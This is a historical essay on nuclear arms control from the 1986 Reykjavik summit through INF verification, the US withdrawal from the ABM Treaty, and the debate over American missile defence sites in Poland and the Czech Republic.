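### Reykjavik, October 1986

In September 1986 Gorbachev asked Reagan for a quick meeting in Iceland or London. American officials expected the meeting to do little more than prepare for a later summit. Their briefing book, which Savranskaya and Blanton published, suggested that the two leaders might at best settle on a number of missile warheads between the American proposal of 5,500 and the Soviet proposal of 6,400.

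Gorbachev arrived in Reykjavik with a much larger package. He proposed halving all strategic weapons, removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and barring withdrawal from the ABM Treaty for ten years, a shorter period than he had sought before. He had also told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that he was prepared to make concessions over British and French nuclear forces. In return, he wanted SDI confined to the laboratory.

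By the afternoon of 12 October the two sides were exchanging written texts. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986) reproduces most of the wording. The two positions were closer than the later quarrel might suggest.

| Subject | Soviet position | Final American text |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
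| Testing | No tests of space components in space; laboratory work allowed | Whatever research, development and testing the ABM Treaty permits |
| First five years | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
| Next five years | Eliminate the other half | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| After ten years | Negotiate over what to do next | Either side may deploy defences, unless both agree otherwise |

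The two texts differed over bombers, which the American one would have let both sides keep after 1996. This disagreement disappeared when Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons, according to the American notes, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). Gorbachev answered that they could do that, and George Shultz, the secretary of state, said, "Let's do it."

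Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on testing. Reagan confirmed that he had left out the word "laboratory" deliberately. His text included a promise to obey the ABM Treaty, but the two governments disagreed about what the treaty allowed. On the traditional, "narrow" reading, it banned tests of space-based defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration had claimed that the correct reading was broader and allowed tests of systems that used new technologies. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* recounts that several European allies objected, and that Shultz then promised to follow the narrow reading while maintaining that the broad one was fully justified. Gorbachev feared that a promise only to obey the treaty would let Washington test weapons in orbit and claim to be complying.

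Shultz reasonably told reporters that Moscow was trying to change the treaty, since nothing in it confined research to a laboratory. Gorbachev more or less conceded this when he spoke of strengthening the treaty. Afterwards, according to *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, he said publicly that he had not asked Reagan to give up the programme. That was literally true, but Reagan believed that useful research would eventually have to move outside the laboratory.

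Each man also said he would face criticism at home if he gave way. Reagan said he had promised Americans he would not give up SDI, and that conservative critics were already attacking him. In the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, Gorbachev replied that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let the United States test in space while both sides were disarming. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev said he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but that this was a matter of principle.

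Gorbachev's fear had some basis. A defence of 150 interceptors that stops 28% of 200 surviving warheads would stop 56% if arms cuts halved the survivors to 100. Reagan replied that nobody would deploy a defence for ten years, and by then there would be no missiles left for it to threaten. That works if both sides finish disarming, but it is less reassuring if one of them stops halfway, because the Soviet Union would then have a much smaller force and the United States might already have tested most of what it needed for a defence.

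Reagan suggested postponing the question of testing to a later meeting in Washington. Gorbachev refused, because "without that there was no package". The Soviet side had tied every cut to the limits on SDI, so the agreement to halve strategic weapons and the understanding on European missiles lapsed along with the proposal to abolish everything. Earlier in the session Gorbachev had warned that if a deal produced a winner and a loser, "the loser would take steps to undermine the agreement".

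Savranskaya and Blanton find no direct contradictions between the American and Soviet records. The American record ends with Gorbachev sending his regards to Nancy Reagan, while the Soviet one ends with Reagan telling Gorbachev, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway". Christopher Klein, in a popular history of the summit, quotes a similar accusation but attributes it to Gorbachev. He also quotes what Reagan wrote in his diary about the Soviet terms, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell."

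### Moscow unties European missiles

A Reagan directive written after the summit, the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, complained that Moscow had linked every area of nuclear arms control in a single package aimed at killing SDI. For a few months Gorbachev tried to save the package by asking for less. On 30 October 1986 he and his colleagues discussed allowing tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, but still not in space. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, considered even this a serious concession. Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that Gorbachev had by then "largely accepted" Reagan's formula for research. That seems a little strong, since Reagan had refused to rule out tests in space.

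The Reagan administration was no longer able to respond. In November Shultz refused to discuss new Soviet proposals on what the ABM Treaty allowed. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, was about to damage Reagan's authority, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were warning that eliminating ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces.

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev offered to sign an agreement on intermediate-range missiles without the rest of the package. They were the easiest part to separate because giving them up was less risky than cutting intercontinental missiles. An SS-20 could not reach most of the United States, so giving it up did little to weaken Soviet retaliation against an American first strike, whatever happened to SDI.

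Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were based, and so went further than the zero option of 1981. The United States gave up the missiles it had deployed since 1983 but made no concession on SDI.

### Checking a missile that moves

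The verification methods of 1972 would not have been enough for this treaty, because satellites can count silos but cannot reliably track missiles that trucks can move overnight. In the first round of negotiations, the United States therefore asked for inspections anywhere and at any time. Soviet officials refused because they believed inspectors would use this access to learn the strengths and weaknesses of other Soviet weapons.

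American officials became less enthusiastic about on-site inspections as an agreement grew more likely. Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in the United States, where they might have learned about stealth aircraft, advanced radar and manufacturing methods. In the online appendix to their study, Coe and Vaynman report that the Central Intelligence Agency advised doing without on-site inspections altogether. Critics inside the government called the original plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into even a cereal factory.

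Soviet objections to inspection were weakening at the same time. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, warned the Politburo that foreign inspectors of Soviet divisions in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the divisions' poor organisation. The Politburo's civilian members overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that resistance to inspection had basically been an effort to hide weaknesses. Embarrassment was much less serious than military vulnerability, and it fell mainly on the generals. By 1987 Moscow was offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, while the Americans asked only to post them at the gates. Coe and Vaynman suspect that some of these Soviet offers were bluffs.

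The hardest technical problem concerned one Soviet factory. It had made the banned SS-20 and would go on making the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two looked alike and had the same first stage. Inspectors would learn a great deal about the SS-25 if they opened every canister that left the plant, but the factory could keep producing SS-20s if they opened none.

The second stages of the two missiles had different dimensions, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring that stage alone. American engineers proposed an X-ray machine at the factory gate that could do this through the closed canister. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built a full-scale site to test the monitoring equipment, and American experts then had to explain the method to their Soviet counterparts. Even after the treaty came into force, Soviet officials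 complained that some images covered several centimetres more than the rules allowed.

The two governments first exchanged data on the numbers and locations of their missiles, launchers and support facilities. Inspectors visited the declared sites to check the data, watched the destruction of missiles, and returned to confirm that sites had closed. They could also make a limited number of visits at short notice. American monitors were stationed permanently outside the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet monitors outside a plant at Magna, Utah.

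By the 1991 deadline, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American. Negotiators had known that the Soviet Union might be able to hide some missiles. A complete ban made that risk easier to accept, because a single SS-20 seen anywhere would prove a violation. A hidden force would also have been hard to maintain without test flights or crew training that the other side might notice. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and the treaty lasted until 2019.

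### Krasnoyarsk and the strategic missiles

Gorbachev still insisted that an agreement on strategic missiles depended on limits to missile defence. The United States had its own complaint, about Soviet compliance with the ABM Treaty. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help to guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites had found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Satellite images showed the radar's location and orientation but could not establish its purpose.

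At Reykjavik, Reagan cited the radar as evidence that Moscow cared less about the treaty than it claimed. He first told Gorbachev that the Soviets should "knock it down". Later in the same session, according to the State Department notes, he said he was not asking them to do so and would keep quiet about the radar outside the room if the two leaders could agree on SDI. This was an offer of linkage, since the United States would overlook a violation of one part of the treaty to get its way on another.

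In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, Reagan told his delegation to the 1988 five-yearly review of the treaty to seek the dismantling of the Krasnoyarsk radar and of radar equipment at Gomel, in Belarus. A Soviet statement published by the Federation of American Scientists (1988) maintained that American officials who visited Gomel had seen the parts being used to test antennas for the civilian economy.

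In September 1989, Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. The next month he admitted to the Soviet legislature that the radar violated the treaty. The violation had achieved very little militarily, because the Americans spotted the radar long before it could work and the Soviet Union dismantled it before it became operational. But Moscow had denied the violation for six years, which made its other assurances harder to believe.

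At the same meeting in September, Shevardnadze also dropped the Soviet demand that an agreement on defences come before a treaty on strategic arms. The Soviet Union kept a weaker form of the link. In June 1991, shortly before the two countries signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Soviet delegation declared that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, or a serious breach of it, could justify a Soviet withdrawal from START. The American side answered that if the United States used its legal rights under the ABM Treaty, this would not be a valid reason for the Soviet Union to leave START.

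Moscow gave up much less with this statement than with the Reykjavik package. It allowed the cuts to begin and kept a threat in reserve. But the threat had an obvious weakness, because leaving START would also release the United States from its limits. A Soviet Union short of money might then have hurt itself more than Washington.

### What changed Soviet policy?

Supporters of NATO's deployment can point to a change in the Soviet position. In 1981 the Soviet Union refused to destroy its intermediate-range missiles in return for the cancellation of the American ones. In 1987, with the American missiles in place, it agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. It also had good reason to want the Pershing IIs removed: Podvig notes that Soviet engineers worked hard to make the missile defence around Moscow capable of intercepting them.

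The timing makes this inconclusive. The first missiles arrived in 1983, but according to Podvig the Soviet Union did not significantly change its negotiating positions before the talks resumed. The large concessions came under Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. It seems likely that the deployment gave the Soviet Union something worth bargaining for, and that it took a new leader to accept the bargain. Gorbachev might have cut Soviet missiles even without the American deployment, but it is hard to see why he would have signed a treaty that removed all of them.

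The claim for SDI is weaker. It holds that Reagan forced the Soviet Union to make concessions by confronting it with a technological race it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, believes the programme played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Reykjavik shows that SDI mattered to Gorbachev. But if he had offered to cut missiles only to get limits on SDI, he should have withdrawn the offer for good when Reagan refused those limits. Instead he gave up the intermediate-range missiles four months later without them, and his government later agreed to cut strategic missiles without them too. This fits Podvig's argument that Soviet leaders wanted the reductions anyway and saw SDI as an obstacle to them.

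There is also little sign that SDI overloaded the Soviet economy. In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons, but many of the projects already existed. Design bureaus had relabelled them, which made funding easier to get. Most of the new work never got beyond paper studies.

One Soviet project was a prototype for a laser weapon in space, called Skif. By early 1987 it had become a diplomatic problem, since Moscow was trying to stop the United States from testing such weapons. In February officials cancelled the onboard experiments that looked like weapons tests. The launch went ahead in May, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Podvig thinks this failure probably spared the Soviet Union a diplomatic setback.

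Soviet scientists had meanwhile been telling their leaders that the threat was distant. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, which began work soon after Reagan's speech, concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Other specialists worked on cheap ways to get past a defence, such as missiles that burned their engines for a shorter time, spun to spread a laser's heat, or released decoys. One design replaced the single second stage of the SS-18, a large intercontinental missile, with eight small ones, giving a defence many more targets to face early in the flight.

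If Gorbachev had this advice before Reykjavik, as Savranskaya and Blanton say he did, it cannot by itself explain why he refused to give way there but gave way in February 1987. He may have needed more than a scientific opinion. Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry for a detailed plan to counter SDI. They presented it in July 1987, after the decision to separate the European missiles from SDI, though some of the work in it dated from 1984. Also in February, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, argued at a conference in Moscow for dropping the link to SDI. The advice probably made it safe to abandon the linkage, but the timing probably depended on Gorbachev's wish for an agreement and Reagan's evident refusal to trade SDI away.

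Velikhov's estimate also makes the failure at Reykjavik look more wasteful. If no prototype was likely before 2000, the United States would have lost little by keeping its research in the laboratory for ten years, and the Soviet Union would have lost little by allowing a few tests in space. The leaders gave up very large reductions over experiments that would probably not have produced a usable weapon by 1996. However, neither could be sure of that in 1986, and each thought he would lose support at home if he gave way.

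Podvig's account depends heavily on the papers of one official, Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. Even if nobody discusses a trade in those papers, someone may have done so elsewhere. The papers are still a better guide to Soviet motives than most of the older evidence. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes that earlier writing on SDI relied almost entirely on American sources.

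SDI also strengthened people in the Soviet Union who wanted to keep building weapons. A gliding warhead designed to evade defences flew twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to a later American missile defence. The Soviet defence industry also used the bargaining-chip argument. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried to cancel an anti-satellite weapon, the IS-MU, to improve its position in the talks. The industry replied that the Soviet Union might need the weapon against American satellites or as leverage in negotiations. The industry won, and the IS-MU was in service from April 1991 until Russia retired it in August 1993.

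## The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations under the ABM Treaty after the Soviet collapse in 1991. By the end of the decade, American officials wanted a defence against a few missiles from North Korea or Iran, but the treaty did not allow a nationwide defence. President Bill Clinton tried to get Russia's consent to amend the treaty, and his successor, George W. Bush, withdrew from it.

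### Clinton's proposed amendment

The United States first formally proposed negotiating changes to the treaty in January 1999, and Russia refused, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Putin's Boost-Phase Defense* (2000). A year later American negotiators in Geneva handed over a draft protocol, which soon leaked. The Arms Control Association's *Leaked Documents Detail U.S. ABM Strategy* (2000) reports that the draft would have let each country deploy 100 interceptors in one region, use its early-warning radars to guide them, and build one more radar anywhere on its territory.

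The treaty already allowed the same number of interceptors, 100 at one site, but they could protect only the capital or a missile field. Under the draft, they could protect the whole country. The radars also mattered because they take years to build, and a country that already has them can add interceptors fairly quickly.

The Americans said the system was not directed against Russia. They also handed over a *Unilateral Statement*, which predicted that the North Korean and Iranian threat would grow and that the United States would then need more interceptors, more radars and a second region. This prediction must have made the assurance less convincing. With two interceptors fired at each warhead, as in the earlier example, 100 interceptors would stop about 37 of 200 surviving warheads, or 19%. A second region of the same size would double that.

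Clinton hoped to combine the amendment with START III, a new treaty on deeper cuts in offensive weapons. Cirincione and Wolfsthal (2000), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubted that any such bargain could pass, because the Senate was unlikely to approve an agreement that restricted missile defences and Russia would surely reject one that did not. On 1 September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor, citing opposition abroad and doubts about the technology.

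### Russia's conditions for START II

Meanwhile the Russian parliament was using START II, which the two countries had signed in January 1993, to protect the ABM Treaty. START II would have cut each side to at most 3,500 strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. These missiles are tempting targets, since an attacker can use two warheads on a silo and destroy ten. They are also a cheap way to counter a missile defence, because a country can add warheads without building more missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma*, some members of the Duma, the lower house, argued that American defences would be especially dangerous once Russia had given up these missiles.

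The Duma approved START II on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131. The ratification law, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, linked START II to the ABM Treaty in two articles. Article 9 barred START II from taking effect until the United States had ratified a set of agreements signed in 1997, several of which concerned the ABM Treaty. Article 2 gave Russia the right to withdraw from START II if the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

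Article 9 was the bigger obstacle. The 1997 agreements defined which shorter-range defences the ABM Treaty allowed and which former Soviet states belonged to it. Ratifying them would have reaffirmed a treaty that many Republican senators wanted to end, and Clinton never submitted them to the Senate. In the same month as the Duma vote, *START III and the ABM Treaty* (Podvig, 2000) called START II "almost irrelevant" and its chances of taking effect very dim.

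The Duma's link was stronger than the Soviet statement of 1991, which had only threatened withdrawal from START after the cuts had begun. Article 9 meant that Russia would not have to destroy any missiles under START II until the Senate acted. But if the other side never meets such a condition, neither side benefits from the treaty.

### Bush's two options

Bush first met Vladimir Putin, Russia's president since 2000, in Slovenia on 16 June 2001. According to the White House notes, Putin asked about the treaty, "What does it prevent you from doing?" Bush gave one example, intercepting missiles just after launch, but his main complaint was that the treaty "codifies hostility, not stability". New limits might have allowed such interceptions, but it is hard to think of an amendment that would have resolved his main complaint.

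Washington suggested that the two countries jointly set the treaty aside, but Russia declined, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). In Genoa in July, the presidents agreed to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together. Russian newspapers treated this as a retreat, and Putin told his cabinet that there had been no breakthrough and that Russia still supported the treaty.

Bush made a more specific offer in a telephone call on 8 November, recorded in the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (2001). If Putin agreed that the United States could test without restrictions, Washington would share information with Moscow and stay in the treaty "for a period of time". Otherwise, Bush would withdraw at a later date, and testing would begin after the six months' notice. Meduza's *We speak of our friendship* (2026), a report on the declassified calls, leaves out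 the offer to stay, which makes Bush appear less willing to bargain than he was.

Bush's offer still gave Russia little. Russia would have kept the ban on deploying a national defence for an unstated time, but given up the limits on testing that Gorbachev had refused to loosen at Reykjavik. Bush had little reason to offer more, because lawful withdrawal would give him nearly everything he wanted within six months. Putin had said at the start of the call that the treaty should take "needed flexibility" into account, but he responded to the offer only by saying that he would think about it and had several options to discuss in person.

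They met the following week without agreeing. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia wanted legally binding treaties that spelled out each side's obligations, while the Bush administration thought such treaties unnecessary between countries that were no longer enemies. Each position suited its government, because the United States could afford to build more than Russia could and so would have given up more by accepting limits.

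### Notice, and a quiet reaction

On 13 December 2001 Bush gave Russia formal notice of withdrawal, which under the treaty had to name the extraordinary events that justified leaving. In the note, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the United States cited states and groups seeking long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction, and said that some had "recently" shown they were prepared to use such weapons against it. The attackers of 11 September had used airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped, but the treaty let each party judge for itself whether its supreme interests were at risk.

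Putin answered the same day. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), he acknowledged the American right to leave and said the decision was a mistake but not a surprise. He said Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences, so the decision did not threaten its security. The White House welcomed the statement and agreed with him.

The treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, announced that work on interceptor silos in Alaska would begin within days, and wrote that he had "full confidence" that leaving would not cause an arms race with Russia. The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002) includes his article and the Russian reply. Sergei Ivanov, the Russian defence minister, said the American system existed "in virtual space", according to the environmental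 group Bellona (2002), and saw no need to retaliate. But Dmitry Rogozin, who headed the Duma's foreign affairs committee, called the withdrawal a big political mistake.

On 14 June the Russian Foreign Ministry declared that START II could no longer take effect and that Russia was not bound to avoid actions that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, considered the declaration more symbolic than substantive, because the treaty had never been in force and probably never would have been.

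Bush and Putin had already signed a replacement, the Moscow Treaty, on 24 May. Putin got the binding document he wanted, but it was only a few paragraphs long. Each country would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty would expire. The treaty set no timetable for the reductions, did not ban missiles with several warheads and did not require either side to destroy the warheads it removed. Either side could leave on three months' notice. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so each side had to rely on its satellites and on the inspections under START, which would end in 2009. The Duma, quoted in STAR Site (2002), said the new treaty helped "to limit the damage" from the American withdrawal.

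### What the withdrawal undid

The ABM Treaty permitted everything the United States did in withdrawing, but the withdrawal removed the condition on which Moscow had accepted other arms limits. The Soviet Union had frozen its offensive missiles in 1972 alongside a cap on missile defences, and the Duma had approved START II in 2000 on the understanding that the cap would last.

Russia enforced the condition selectively. It abandoned START II, which would have taken away its multi-warhead missiles, but did not carry out its threat of 1991. It stayed in the first START treaty, which gave it inspections in the United States and limits on American forces. Moscow gave up little by dropping START II and may have welcomed its end. But the ban on land-based missiles with several warheads never returned, and both the Moscow Treaty and New START let each side put as many warheads as it liked on a missile,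 within the overall total. Boese was right that START II was nearly dead, but the American withdrawal also removed a reason to revive it.

The end of the treaty also left Russia without any legal limit on American missile defences. In later disputes, especially over sites in Europe, Russia asked for a legally binding guarantee that these defences would not be directed at its forces. Washington offered political assurances instead, much as it had in January 2000. Russia wanted another legal promise even though the United States had left a treaty of "unlimited duration" on six months' notice. One possible reason is that a government has to end even a weak treaty in public, with notice and stated reasons, but can drop a political assurance without telling anyone.

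### The weapons Putin presented in 2018

On 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before a presidential election, Putin showed the Russian parliament a set of new weapons and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal. Lamb and Grego (2026) accept the connection in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, arguing that leaving the treaty and deploying a defence gave Russia and China a powerful incentive to "accelerate" the development of weapons that could get past it. Putin claimed more than acceleration, and the weapons' origins only partly support his claim.

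The clearest problem is Avangard, a gliding warhead that manoeuvres on its way to the target. Its ancestor, a Soviet glider, flew in 1990, while the ABM Treaty was still in force. The 2004 test came after the treaty had ended, so the withdrawal may have revived the project but did not create it.

Sarmat, a very large missile with many warheads, is newer, and work on it began around 2010. But it replaces the SS-18, an ageing Soviet missile made in Ukraine that Russia would have needed to replace with or without an American defence. START II would have banned both missiles. Kinzhal, a missile launched from aircraft, closely resembles Iskander, a ground-launched missile whose design predates 2002. Kinzhal is a regional weapon that could reach parts of Alaska from Russian airspace but not the contiguous United States, so it adds little to Russia's ability to retaliate against most American targets.

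The best candidates are the two strangest weapons, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. The cruise missile could approach from directions that American radars do not cover well, and the drone would avoid missile defences altogether. Neither makes much sense for a country that can rely on ordinary ballistic missiles. It is harder to establish when Russia started work on them. The drone first came to wide attention in 2015, when Russian television showed a document describing it. Putin also presented a laser, but said too little about it to connect it with the treaty.

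### Had the treaty outlived its use?

Defenders of the withdrawal can point to Russia's mild response in 2002. Putin said that Russia was safe, his defence minister saw nothing to retaliate against, and the two countries signed a treaty cutting their arsenals three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended. Russia and NATO set up a joint council in the same month as the signing. The number of deployed strategic warheads kept falling for years, as Wolfowitz had predicted. On this view, the ABM Treaty was made for a rivalry that had ended, and it kept the United States from testing and sharing defences against states that had never signed it.

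The size of the American system supports this view too. By 2018 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at a single site. On the same assumptions as before, they would stop 16 or 17 of 200 surviving warheads, about 8%. Almost all were in Alaska, where Clinton's draft would have permitted them.

Critics reply that Russia's mild reaction in 2002 is weak evidence that it was indifferent. Russia was silent partly because it did not expect the United States to deploy a defence soon, according to the Arms Control Association. Putin also wanted American help on trade and terrorism and a better relationship with NATO, and he could not have stopped the withdrawal by protesting. His tone changed once the plans became concrete. According to the National Security Archive, Bush told him in 2007, "I didn't realize the harshness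 of your reaction to the system", and took the blame.

Critics also argue that Moscow, as in 1972, valued the treaty mostly for what it stopped the United States from building later. Without the treaty's limits, Russian planners had to prepare for the defences the United States might have in 20 years. New weapons take a decade or more to develop, so one would expect the harm from withdrawal to first become visible around 2018, as it did.

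This argument is plausible but hard to disprove, since almost anything Russia built after 2002 can count as a delayed response. Relations also worsened over Iraq, NATO's enlargement and Ukraine, and oil revenue gave Russia more money for weapons. Putin had an obvious interest in presenting his programmes as forced on him. Lamb and Grego are arguing against a new American missile defence, and the weapons of 2018 help their case.

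The most useful evidence would be Russian programme and budget papers from about 1999 to 2007, like the Kataev papers that Podvig used for the 1980s. If funding for the glider and the nuclear-powered weapons jumped in 2002 or 2003, before the first interceptors were ready, the loss of the treaty probably mattered in itself. If funding jumped only after the United States announced plans for missile defence sites in Europe, that would suggest the sites were the cause. If funding followed oil revenue, Putin's explanation was mostly a justification after the fact.

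Papers of this kind could also show what the planners feared. If they were reacting to the interceptors in Alaska, an amended treaty on Clinton's terms would have provoked the same programmes, and leaving the treaty did little additional harm. If they assumed hundreds of interceptors because nothing ruled them out anymore, the amendment would have benefited both countries considerably. I suspect they were planning for hundreds, at least with the nuclear-powered weapons, because 44 interceptors are a weak reason to build them.

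## American missile defence sites in Poland, the Czech Republic and Romania

In January 2007 the Bush administration asked Poland and the Czech Republic to open formal talks on hosting part of the nationwide missile defence that the ABM Treaty had forbidden. Poland would host ten interceptors in silos at Redzikowo, a former military base in the north. The Czech Republic would host a large radar in the Brdy military training area southwest of Prague, and a smaller radar would go to an unnamed country closer to Iran. *Long-Range Ballistic Missile Defense in Europe* (Hildreth and Ek, 2009) gives a completion date of 2013 and a cost of at least $4 billion.

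The stated purpose was to stop long-range missiles from Iran, which did not yet have any. American intelligence analysts thought Iran might be able to test an intercontinental missile by 2015 with significant foreign help. In November 2007 they concluded that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, said the finding did not change the plan.

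### Russia's technical objection

Ten interceptors, fired two at each warhead as in the earlier example, would stop about four of 200 surviving Russian warheads, or 2%. Russian officials worried more about what the United States might add later. General Yuriy Baluyevskiy (2007), the chief of the General Staff, wrote that Russia saw the sites as part of a worldwide system that the United States could reinforce at any time. He argued that later interceptors might carry several warheads each and that the silos might one day hold offensive missiles. He compared the American briefings to daily progress reports from a neighbour who is mining your house against terrorists and keeps the detonator.

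American officials replied that the interceptors could not reach Russian missiles. A missile fired from western Russia at the United States flies north, away from Poland, so an interceptor has to chase it. The head of the American missile defence programme said his interceptors were "not fast enough", according to Via Satellite (2007).

Lewis and Postol, in *European Missile Defense*, calculated instead that the interceptor, with early tracking from the Czech radar, could catch missiles from essentially every Russian field west of the Urals. The interceptor was a large rocket built from Minuteman parts, but it carried a 70-kilogram device for ramming its target instead of about 1,100 kilograms of warheads and equipment, so it would fly about 40% faster than the Russian missile.

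They also worried that the radar could be expanded. Its antenna would start with about 20,000 transmitting modules but had room for more than 300,000. Filling it would multiply both its power and its effective area by about 17, and so the number of targets it could handle by nearly 300 (17 × 17). At the 2007 price of $1,000 each, the extra modules would cost roughly $280 million, which was small compared with the $4 billion for the sites. But the United States would have had to rebuild the antenna completely, and factories could not yet make modules fast enough.

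In *Ted Postol on missile defense* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2007), Podvig agreed that the official American claim was wrong, but thought it debatable whether the error mattered. Lewis and Postol argued that balloon decoys would easily defeat the system. Russia's strongest argument therefore concerned a much larger defence, better able to recognise decoys, that the United States might later build on the same sites. American officials could not disprove that argument by describing the ten interceptors they had planned.

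Putin countered in June and July 2007 by offering to share data from a radar Russia used in Azerbaijan and a newer one in southern Russia, and to accept American interceptors in Turkey, in Iraq or at sea. Lewis and Postol thought this arrangement would defend more of Europe and pose no threat to Russian missiles. American officials objected that the Azerbaijani radar could not guide an interceptor to its target, and said they would use it only in addition to the Polish and Czech sites.

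In October Robert Gates, the defence secretary, suggested that Russia could station people at the Czech radar, and that the United States could leave the system switched off until there was proof of an Iranian threat. This would have combined on-site inspection with a moratorium. The same day, Bush called the need for the system "urgent". Russia rejected a written American proposal in November, saying that it left out Gates's points. The Czechs had not agreed to Russian inspectors. Their foreign minister, Karel Schwarzenberg, said that if Russians wanted to check something on Czech soil, "they will have to speak with us first".

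### The hosts wait for Washington

The Czech government signed its agreement in July 2008. Poland held out for help with its own air defences and signed in August, less than two weeks after Russian troops entered Georgia. In return it received stronger American security guarantees and the promise of a battery of Patriot missiles, which can shoot down aircraft and short-range missiles. Neither the guarantees nor the Patriots were much use against Iran. Many Poles valued the agreement mainly because it would put an American base on their territory, which they saw as a guarantee against Russia.

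In polls, most Poles opposed the base and 60% to 70% of Czechs opposed the radar. Neither country's parliament ratified its agreement. The American Congress would not release construction money until both parliaments had ratified, while many Polish and Czech politicians wanted to know before ratifying whether the next American president would build the sites. Olaf Osica, a Polish analyst, said that one of the worst outcomes for Warsaw would be to ratify and then find that the Americans "are no longer committed to it".

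On 5 November 2008, the day after Barack Obama was elected US president, Russia's new president, Dmitry Medvedev, threatened to put Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad if the United States built the sites. Kaliningrad is a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. The missiles have a range of up to 500 kilometres, so the INF Treaty did not ban them. Medvedev and Putin, now prime minister, soon added that Russia would drop the plan if Washington dropped the sites. In January 2009 Russian media reported that Moscow had suspended it.

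The threat required almost nothing of Russia, since it had not moved any missiles. The offer to withdraw the threat was worth little because Russia was already gradually replacing its older short-range missiles with Iskanders, and the brigade in Kaliningrad would probably have received them eventually.

### Obama's letter to Medvedev

Obama had promised only to support missile defences that worked, which left him room to change the plan. In February 2009, Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, proposed in Brookings' *Statement before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs* that Washington pause construction for two or three years, because the sites were on course to be finished before Iran had long-range missiles.

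That month an American diplomat, William Burns, delivered a letter from Obama to Medvedev in Moscow. It answered one that Medvedev had sent shortly after the inauguration. The New York Times reported on 3 March that Obama had suggested in the letter that he would back off from deploying the system if Moscow helped to stop Iran from developing long-range weapons. The Tech reprinted the story as *In Secret Letter Last Month, Obama Offered Deal To Russia* (2009).

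Obama said this was inaccurate. He told reporters that he had written a long letter about many subjects, including terrorism and the Afghan border, and that it repeated his public position. He said the system was aimed at Iran, so progress in turning Iran away from nuclear weapons "reduces the pressure for, or the need for a missile defense system". An American official quoted by Inside Defense said Russia could not earn a suspension by trying to help, because "the threat has to go away". Medvedev also denied a deal while visiting Madrid. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Says No U.S. Quid Pro Quo* quotes him as saying, "No one sets conditions on these issues with trade-offs," and DW's *No Trade-Off* (2009) reports that he called haggling "not productive".

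Neither government released the text at the time, but the denials are consistent with a real link. In the version that Obama rejected, Russia would be rewarded for its help. In his own version, the future of the sites depended on what happened in Iran, whether or not Russia had caused it. This still gave Russia a reason to help, but a weaker one, because Russia might put pressure on Iran, fail, and get nothing.

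Both presidents had reasons to avoid the word "trade". Obama did not want Poland and the Czech Republic to think he was giving up their agreements in a deal with Moscow. If Medvedev had spoken of a trade, he would have annoyed Iran, a customer for Russian arms and nuclear technology. He would also have accepted that Russia should make a concession for the removal of sites it said should not be there at all.

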